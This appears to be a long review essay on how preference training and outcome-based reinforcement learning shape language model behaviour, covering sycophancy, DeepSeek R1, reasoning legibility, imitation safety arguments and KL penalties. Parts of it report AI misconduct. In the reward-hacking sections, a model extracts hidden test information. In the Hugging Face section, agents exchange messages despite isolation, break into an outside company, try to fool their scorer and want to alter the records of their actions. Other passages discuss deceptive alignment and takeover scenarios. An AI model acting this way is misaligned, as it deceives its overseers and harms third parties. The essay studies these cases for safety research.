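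A slight preference among raters can change a model's behavior substantially. Suppose a starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time and corrects the user otherwise, and that raters choose the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons. The reward model scores the agreeable answer 0.2 points higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model agrees 76% of the time. If raters instead prefer the correction in 55% of comparisons, the same training lowers agreement to 5%.

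So RLHF has no built-in tendency towards flattery. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise reports that in the published evidence the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparisons. In practice, that bias often favours agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as unusual among language model failures because it often gets worse during the training stage meant to reduce such failures. The paper also derives a remedy, which is to choose the model closest to the usual RLHF solution from those no more sycophantic than the base model. In the example, this would hold agreement at 30%.

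Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, too, though not in every study. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that the studies also differ in model family, preference data and test design.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that sycophantic models want approval. The researchers asked models for feedback on poems, sometimes after telling them that the user liked or disliked the poem. A completely sycophantic model would always be more positive than usual about a poem the user liked and never about one the user disliked. The paper notes that RLHF increases this kind of sycophancy, but so does best-of-n selection, in which a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model's weights, so the flattery it adds must come from the scores, not from a goal the model has acquired.

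Later studies found that chat models yield easily to users. Some complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. Others changed their position when users argued with them, or took either side of a moral conflict depending on whose point of view the user presented. We would expect this if training had taught models to write whatever pleases the user. It is hard to reconcile with a lasting goal about the subject under discussion, because a model that tells both sides of a dispute they are right isn't trying to make either side win.

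A model that pursued approval as a goal would also change its methods when flattery stopped working. It would argue with users who enjoy argument and criticize the work of users who distrust praise. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends asking the same question with the user's opinion reversed and measuring agreement and correctness separately, which would show how strongly the user's opinion affects the answer. Adding users who say they dislike being agreed with would come closer to showing whether the model pursues approval or has a habit of agreeing.

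*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* suggests a closer connection with goals. It proposes that flattery and the harmful actions some models take when their existence is threatened are two strategies within one relationship to people, one for normal conditions and the other for emergencies. This is an interpretation of existing results, but researchers could test it directly. If it is correct, the models that flatter users most should also be among the most willing to act against them under threat.

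The best-known case of sycophancy was an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their bad ideas. Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, traces this to tuning on users' thumbs-up ratings, which favoured whatever responses users would click on. OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the behaviour, and the company withdrew the update within days.

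GPT-4o was still popular when OpenAI moved to retire it in February 2026. Users' protests made national news, and some pleaded for the only model that, in their words, "still feels human". An agent that wanted to survive might have tried to win users' attachment over many conversations so that they would fight to keep it running, but training on approval could have had the same effect on a model with no aim beyond its next answer.

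## What has reinforcement learning on task outcomes changed?

Since about 2024, developers have also rewarded models for results that a program can check, regardless of whether people prefer the text. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with a known one. In programming, it runs the model's code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and models trained this way usually write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

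In RLHF, human raters or a model trained to predict their judgments score the answer, so its wording affects the reward. Outcome rewards depend only on the result, so nobody needs to have written or approved the text leading up to it, or even be able to follow it. The episodes are also much longer. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens on one problem, and in agent tasks it also runs commands and reads their output.

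### One training step

The best-documented case is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes two models. DeepSeek trained the one it calls R1-Zero on outcome rewards directly from a base model of 671 billion parameters, with no instruction tuning or RLHF in between. A single training step went as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning and its final answer in separately marked parts.
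2. A program gave each answer 1 point if the result was correct and 0 if it wasn't, plus a reward for using the required format.
3. The program compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of all 16 answers to the same question, giving the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
4. An update to the weights made the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

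Suppose all 16 answers use the right format and 4 are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If none is correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a mistaken step and a sentence in Chinese, the update makes those more likely too. Over many answers, text that doesn't affect the result should become more likely about as often as it becomes less likely, but the reward never moves it back towards what people write.

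The KL penalty could do that, but DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. If each period of 400 steps reached its optimum, the reweighting would compound, and after $n$ periods the result would be

$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 periods, so the penalty tying R1-Zero to its base model was very weak.

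When the penalty is this weak, the optimum for a right-or-wrong reward is almost exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct, like the image predictor conditioned on a cat. In theory, outcome training fits the idea of a conditioned predictor better than RLHF does, because the condition is clear. But the model trains on a limited number of its own answers and has to generalize from them, so it may learn a different distribution.

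During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning. DeepSeek hadn't fine-tuned it on examples of this style, but the model could have picked it up in pretraining. DeepSeek found that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as a good deal of mathematical reasoning.

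R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek reintroduced imitation to make the second model, R1. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model produced more examples like these, and DeepSeek trained the base model on several thousand of them. This supervised training gave R1's reasoning its most human feature, its first-person voice. R1 usually writes "I", while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek chose this voice because users find it more engaging, and warned that it reflects the company's design rather than humanlike intelligence.

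DeepSeek's results from each stage help separate the effects of the different kinds of training. The AlpacaEval test uses a language model to judge which answers people would prefer.

| Model | Most recent training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Outcome rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Supervised, on the rewritten reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Outcome rewards and a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
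| R1 Dev3 | Supervised, on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Outcome and preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 |

Training on outcome rewards alone made DeepSeek's model strong at mathematics but unappealing as an assistant. The last training stage, which included preference rewards, raised its AlpacaEval score by 25 points and barely affected its mathematics performance. DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model began to exploit the reward model. In one run, the model's reward kept rising while its programming results got worse.

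### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way can do anything that its base model couldn't. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving both models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It shows how reliable a model is when $k$ is 1, and which problems the model can solve at all when $k$ is in the hundreds.

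Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45%, compared with 6% for the base model. With 128 attempts at each, the average chance of at least one success is 50% for the trained model and 96% for the base model.

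Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew, in mathematics within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

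A model with many attempts may guess the right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it had solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On two competition problems, the base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers. Distillation, which is supervised training to imitate a stronger model's solutions, extended the range of problems a model could solve more than reinforcement learning did in these experiments.

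The ideal solution for a right-or-wrong reward explains only half of this. Conditioning the base model on a correct answer shouldn't add solutions it lacks, but it also shouldn't remove its ability to solve any problem. If the trained models did lose the ability to solve some problems, training must have fallen short of the ideal. One likely reason is that a problem the model rarely solves usually gives no training signal, while training on other problems keeps changing the weights.

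*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that training mainly improves the odds of answers the base model can already produce. It examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement was in formatting, but in another run, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the scoring ignored format. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and likewise concluded that training changes which outputs they favour, not how they represent arithmetic errors.

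Other results favor the trained model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that at 7 billion parameters the base model caught up with the trained model on AIME problems as the number of attempts grew, but at 32 billion the trained model stayed ahead throughout. It also warns that pass@k depends on the sampling settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that training promotes correct reasoning.

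*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the most striking counterexample. On one family of programming puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model never produced a full solution in 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, so its success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. After several stages of reinforcement learning, it solved the whole family. But the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't compare the trained model with a base model.

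Sharpening alone could explain the result that *KARL* (2026) takes as a sign that training went beyond sharpening. A search agent did better with two attempts after training than its starting model did with sixteen, but sixteen attempts are few compared with the hundreds that Yue and colleagues used.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes all five in 0.03% of attempts, so a batch of 16 would rarely include a success. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model completes the whole solution 59% of the time. People could call this a new ability or a better use of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the first view, arguing that reinforcement learning improves short steps the base model can already do and so builds long solutions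 that the base model lacked.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes judging individual cases by how often the base model already produces a full solution and whether it can do each step separately. If it produces full solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can only do the steps, training may teach it to combine them. Qu credits Yuan and colleagues with showing this in 2025, using models that had learned two functions separately and then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the other's result. In Qu's own experiments with three small models, models that could do every step could still fail to improve if they never produced a full solution, as expected from the zero advantages in DeepSeek's method. They began to improve after training on a few supervised examples of complete solutions.

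*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes the argument that training a model on its own answers can't amplify an answer that has zero probability. This is true, but it rules out little, because a language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero.

Even if outcome training only made a model's existing solutions more likely, it wouldn't limit the model to human level. A base model can combine familiar steps in ways no person has written down, and a checking program can pick out the rare combination that works. RLHF only needs people to recognize good answers, and outcome rewards don't require even that. R1-Zero's AIME score is poor evidence on this point, since the people who write competition solutions online are usually much better than the average competitor. Yue and colleagues' results don't establish a ceiling, because they tested fairly small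 models and thought that more training and repeated interaction with an environment might take models further.

### Reasoning that people can't read

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models switched between Chinese and English while solving 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, not counting formulas as a change of language.

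| Model | Training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised training and RLHF | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Later version of the above | 29.2% |

RLHF and outcome training affect language switching in opposite directions, so their effects are easy to tell apart. People write and prefer answers in one language, so the earlier kinds of post-training reduced switching, while outcome training increased it. Li and colleagues also followed a smaller model during training and found that switching became more common, and that answers with a switch tended to be more accurate than other answers to the same question. The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well. R1-Zero switched on 10.9% of problems and R1 on 27.1%, the reverse of what DeepSeek reported. Li and colleagues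 suggest this may be because they always took the model's most likely token.

Some of the switching looks like ordinary bilingual speech. QwQ-32B-Preview used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" in Chinese sentences, as a Chinese mathematician might. The switching was also partly useful, since accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points when Li and colleagues blocked English tokens. But the same restriction improved results on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, so the model also switched when staying in Chinese would have worked better. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models switch more on harder tasks, and that their final answers mostly stay in the user's language.

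Nonsense in a model's reasoning is harder to explain as imitation of human writing. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on difficult science questions. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often drifted into random words and stray characters before giving a clear final answer. In one chemistry problem, R1 began reasoning in plain English and later wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model as R1, almost never did this. Claude models' reasoning stayed readable, so reasoning models don't necessarily produce nonsense.

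Jose sampled 100 answers to each question from QwQ and found almost no relation between legibility and accuracy. If the strange text were an efficient private language, answers with more of it should be more accurate. Yet the text wasn't entirely useless to the model. When Jose cut the reasoning off where it became illegible and made QwQ answer at once, it gave 36% more wrong answers. Cutting off any reasoning early may do some harm, though, so this doesn't show that the model needed those particular words.

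Drift seems to be the best explanation, because neither the reward nor a weak KL penalty keeps the reasoning close to human writing. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* supports this somewhat. Several training setups, especially those with high sampling temperatures, produced accurate models whose reasoning contained nonsensical tokens. In such passages, the model no longer imitates human text in the statistical sense. But that alone isn't a sign that the model has a goal, and much of the text doesn't seem to help with the task.

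### Cheating on the task

A program that checks results can have faults, and a model can exploit them to get a high reward without doing the task as intended. This is called reward hacking. It had already occurred under RLHF, in the summaries full of "pls halp" and in DeepSeek's run with a preference reward. With outcome rewards, the model can sometimes also interfere with the system that checks its work.

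In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in training resembling its production runs also became misaligned in other ways. The reward explains why a model learns to cheat, but not why it would misbehave in other ways. Imitation explains that better, as it did for the models trained on insecure code. If so, a model should misbehave less in other ways when its instructions permit the cheating. In the other Anthropic result, a model trained on many kinds of cheating showed no general malice but paid more attention to graders, which fits optimization better. Rewarding a model for cheating can apparently produce either result.

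The evidence from a released model is more direct. In June 2026, the AI evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. In some cases, the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

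The cheating was common enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half its attempts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

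GPT-5.6 Sol used some of its early submissions to find out about the tests. Gathering information that is useful only for a later step looks more like optimizing for a passing result, at least within the task, than like imitating a cheat, because an imitator could use familiar tricks whether or not they worked. Other evidence fits the idea of a character that the prompt brings out. Programmers who game their tests appear in the training data, and METR thinks that the wording of prompts can affect how often models cheat. METR's evaluation didn't examine which stage of training was responsible for the behavior.

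### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Cotra had argued in 2022 that models would learn to play the training game.

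Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a setup mistake. They soon found a general way to produce the answers the test expected, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them, so they kept working on ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring program worked, and less at stealing answers.

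This behavior is hard to explain as imitation alone. The agents pursued a passing score and tried other methods when one failed, as one would expect from a goal-directed system. An agent playing a hacker from a novel would have had less reason to focus on the details of a scoring program. The agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task.

Imitation of humans better explains other behaviour. Agents expressed great excitement at finding one another and spoke of a "collective". Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own task so that others could learn from the result. A system that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this, even if it expected to fail anyway. Helping one's peers is a common theme in human writing, though training in which agents work together could also have taught it. This mix of behaviour suggests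 characters with human habits pursuing a score, and optimization explains what they work towards better than imitation does.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the roughly 1,200 that found the message board were a small and unusual share. There is also little sign that the agents were planning against people. Many wanted to alter the records of their actions, but in the cases the researchers saw, they were always trying to fool the automated scorer.

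It isn't clear how much of this comes from outcome training. The Decoder reported after the incident that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. OpenAI says that reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task itself is useful in many situations, and that it can be hard to tell whether a model treats this as a means or an end.

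Unlike ordinary RLHF, outcome rewards on long tasks can give an agent an incentive to study the test, try something, and use what it learns hours later. But this incentive also ends with the task, so it doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chances in order to help others.

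## Was the safety case for imitation lost when ChatGPT arrived?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical, but carried on. In 2022 and 2023, many alignment researchers thought models that imitated people were less likely to behave this way, and that developers were giving up this protection by training on preferences. But it isn't clear that base models ever had all of this protection, or that ChatGPT's success depended on RLHF.

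### Why an imitator seemed safe

Christiano gave the simplest safety argument for imitation, which is that an imitator won't deliberately do something its demonstrators wouldn't. It can still make mistakes that no person would make, but its training never encourages it to look for unusual actions that work.

Another reason is that prediction gives a model no incentive to control events. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a pure predictor is myopic, meaning it makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

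People also expected imitators to have roughly human abilities, which would make them easier to check and to stop. Hubinger and colleagues saw no reason to think a pure imitator would become more capable than the people it learned from. They thought a predictor could do somewhat better by predicting a person more able than anyone in its data, but it still couldn't produce anything that no conceivable human could. Developers want systems that can do more than people can, so this limit gives them a reason to abandon pure imitation, however safe it is.

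### The defence by Cohen and Hutter

The fullest defence of imitation, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), came out three years after ChatGPT. Cohen and Hutter mainly argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it, so an AI that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain carefully how that training would fail.

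They then answered six arguments that it could fail, most of which involve some part of the network taking over the rest. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. In 2008 he argued that very good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions might seize control of the world to get more resources for the task. Cohen and Hutter replied that these decisions have only ever affected a computation that ends once the prediction is made. A decision-maker inside the network would therefore learn a simple model in which its choices have no effects beyond that computation. To plan a takeover, it would need a more complicated model in which its choices change a physical computer on Earth, which none of its experience would support.

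In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a model able to simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agreed, but pointed out that a planning routine only takes in a goal and a list of possible actions and returns a plan. If the plan for manufacturing computers consists of emails to suppliers, the routine returns those emails but doesn't send them.

David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner might pick up the simpler one. But no person has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world to make sure of it, and a system clever enough to take over the world could surely tell that behavior apart from its human examples.

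Gwern had imagined a model that decides it is writing the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter noted that human authors don't know how to take over the world. A model imitating such an author would describe a takeover, but the steps wouldn't work in reality, even if someone connected the character's actions to the internet.

Christiano makes a stranger argument, which he considers only possibly correct. A predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings outside our world are supplying its data and will insert errors that serve their own ends. The reply is that a hypothesis without these beings explains the same data more simply.

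The last argument concerns deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described in 2019. A network might contain an agent that imitates people well throughout training, so that training doesn't change its goals, and then acts on those goals after release. Cohen and Hutter doubted that such an agent would come to believe it runs on a machine that will still exist after the next weight update, because nothing it observes requires that belief. They also argued that the agent would add little during training, since another part of the network has to work out what a human would do and the agent only approves the result. A component that always approved would work equally well, so updates should gradually replace the agent with something more useful. They admitted that this argument was not conclusive, especially for networks that use the same weights for several purposes.

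These replies make a sudden takeover from inside an imitator look unlikely. Their weakness is that they assume an advanced imitator will also imitate well in situations no human has faced. One critic objected that nobody has ever had the power to dominate everyone else, so we have no data on what people would do with it, and that some would surely use it. A system that can run as thousands of copies is already in a situation no human demonstrator has faced.

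The defence also covers only systems that imitate humans. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term far more dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than human-like. They want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators. RLHF on single answers falls between these categories, while recent training on long agent tasks is much closer to the more dangerous one.

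### Predicting can be harder than writing

Base models may never have had the expected limit on ability. In April 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what people write takes more intelligence than writing it.

His clearest example is a list on the internet that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The list's writer only had to choose the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model that processes the text from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. If the primes have 100 digits, there are about 4 × 10<sup>97</sup> candidates, so a model that can't factor the product loses about 324 bits on the first prime. A model that can factor it loses at most 1 bit, because either prime could come first.

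Many ordinary documents have the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People may spend hours or days on a text that the model has to predict in a limited number of steps per token. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting a particular mistake requires knowing the person well. Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress who plays someone and reproduces their errors without being equally prone to error herself.

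Log loss therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Most of Yudkowsky's critics accepted this but objected to the conclusions he drew from it. One reviewer wrote that the title is a claim about what GPTs are, while the argument only establishes what task they train on. Christiano and Turner had pointed out the same gap in arguments about reward. Others disliked the statement that the task is "harder than being an actual human", since people also face many tasks they can't do perfectly. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky only meant that human-level ability isn't enough to do the task perfectly.

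A more capable predictor usually still writes at the level of the author it is predicting. A perfect predictor would continue a schoolchild's essay with another schoolchild's paragraph. But if a text listed the product of two large primes followed by the primes themselves, a perfect predictor given the product would write the correct factors, which no human could work out. So even without post-training, a perfect predictor can exceed human ability wherever a text records facts that its author didn't have to work out. How far real base models exceed human ability in this way is a separate question, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT-4 was still not as smart as a human in many ways.

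Greater ability doesn't by itself give a model an incentive to control events or make it behave unlike its demonstrators. But it means a base model may have abilities that ordinary prompts never bring out, which later training could put to other uses.

### Predicting text by AI authors

Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about whom the model imitates. They gave text-davinci-002 the heading "The future of AI", and at temperature 0 it wrote some bland paragraphs about jobs and society. When they asked who had written the article, it answered "Sophia" if asked straight after the heading, but "an AI writer" if asked at the end. They inferred that by the end of the article, the model was predicting that its own text probably came from an AI. As they acknowledged, text-davinci-002's fine-tuning may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

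They expected the problem to get worse as AI systems write more of the internet. It also gets worse as those systems improve, because asking for excellent work makes an AI author more likely. In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from two human masters, while in 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose AI systems write 1% of all reports on some subject, and 1 in 100 of their reports is outstanding, compared with 1 in 100,000 reports by people. A predictor given the start of an outstanding report should then assign a 91% probability to an AI author.

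Hubinger and colleagues feared that if a model were asked for something people are very unlikely to produce, such as a complete solution to the alignment problem within a year, it would predict a false solution published by a malign superintelligence to manipulate its readers. The training data wouldn't need to contain any real examples, because the model only has to assign some probability to such an author. The model wouldn't need to be superintelligent either. They compared it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, whose advice nobody should trust. They also noted that predicting the future is more dangerous when the future is likely to contain dangerous AI systems, which is also when help is more needed.

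For most requests, this danger is remote. A model that predicts what an AI would write in a cover letter will produce a typical chatbot cover letter. So far, models trained on earlier chatbots' text have mainly picked up their style and narrowness, as Olmo 3 Think did from two other models. But even this kind of training weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument, which relies on the demonstrators being human. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models in the web data for its base model, so that model was already learning to imitate systems that had been through preference training.

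ChatGPT affected even base models that never went through RLHF. OpenAI put a chatbot in front of millions of people, which helped fill the web with AI-written text, and developers who train on recent web pages now train on some of it. ChatGPT also made it normal to ask a model for an AI character. Hubinger and colleagues thought it highly unsafe to have a powerful predictor predict what an AI would say next, and a chat prompt has the model do this whether or not it has had preference training.

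A predictor's outputs can also affect the world, once people read them or later models train on them. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model that takes these effects into account. Several predictions might each come true if the model made them, so accuracy alone wouldn't determine which one it should make. If it chose whichever made the world easiest to predict, its predictions would start to steer events. They treat this as a risk for future models and report no case of it.

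### What a KL penalty can guarantee

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed why a KL penalty can fail to preserve the safety of imitation when the base model has only learned to imitate people. The penalty is meant to keep a model close to its base model while training makes it more useful, so that if the base model behaves like a person, the new model should avoid what people would refuse to do.

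KL divergences don't add up as ordinary distances do. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it was trained on too little data to rule it out. This raises the imitator's loss by only 0.01 nats. Reinforcement learning can then produce a new model that takes the action every time, and its divergence from the imitator is a modest ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But the new model's divergence from the people is infinite, because they never take that action.

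In general, if the imitator does something with probability $q$, making a model certain to do it carries a penalty of $\ln(1/q)$ nats. The penalty is therefore only as reliable as the imitator's low probabilities, which are based on the least data.

The main theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* applies this to an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Researchers call this method Solomonoff induction. The proof runs roughly as follows:

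1. Take any program that predicts people well, and choose a simple event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts actions that get nearly the maximum reward.
3. The second program is longer, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. If it needs $\Delta$ extra bits, it starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
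4. Until the event happens, both programs predict the data equally well, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
5. When the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a share of about $2^{-\Delta}$. Switching to it costs the new model about $\Delta$ bits.

The extra description adds to the new model's divergence only once, however long the model goes on seeking reward. Suppose the description takes 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. An imitator would practically never switch to reward-seeking by chance. But if a penalty allows an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens can diverge by 1,000 nats in total, which is more than the switch requires. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence over a whole task or lifetime, not the average per token.

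More training data helps very little. As the record of human behaviour grows, the simplest event that has never happened becomes harder to describe, but this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Developers of self-driving cars face this problem in practice, because their cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that the safety of the people being imitated doesn't automatically carry over to an agent optimized against a model of them. It concerns an idealized learner that nobody can build, and it implies danger only if getting nearly the maximum reward is harmful and the agent can find out how to get it, so it does not predict that today's chat models will wait for a strange event and then rebel. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter worked on both papers. The two results are compatible because sampling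 from an imitator rarely produces its most improbable behaviour, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well and can make that behaviour common.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a real language model. In a simulated conversation, an agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral, an open base model, wrote a student's. A small program scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers set a strict limit on how far the agent could diverge from Mixtral over the whole conversation. They had first tried the usual fixed penalty for divergence, but it either failed to restrain the agent once it found a rewarding strategy or was too strong for the agent to learn anything.

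With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student did the same, and the sentiment program scored an empty reply as a neutral 0.5. Because empty replies use so few tokens, many of these rewards fitted into one conversation, and the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With a limit of 10 nats, it used most of its allowance to move towards silence and partly succeeded. In both cases, most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After that, an empty line was the most likely continuation of a series of empty lines.

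Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from Mixtral. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure how teachers behave. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85%.

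In longer conversations with the same total limit, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often.

The experiment had only three runs at the higher limit and four at the lower, and the researchers discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little. It also doesn't confirm the theory's more alarming step, that the best ways of getting reward are simple to describe and so easy to reach. Silence earned reward because of a quirk in the scoring. But the experiment does show that a fairly tight limit on divergence can still allow behaviour that no teacher would recognize.

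A limit on KL divergence is still a better safeguard than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues proved that if developers instead limit total variation distance, another measure of difference, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the model stays close to a perfectly trustworthy person. A KL limit at least prevents impossible actions from becoming possible. But outcome-based training now often uses a very weak KL penalty or none, so many developers lack even this protection.

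### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to regularize towards a different kind of imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all the explanations that fit the data. This one keeps only the leading explanations and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

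Suppose three explanations of a programmer's behaviour fit the data equally well.

| Next action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Edit the code | 30% | 38% | 35% | 34.3% | 30% |
| Delete the project | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 10% |

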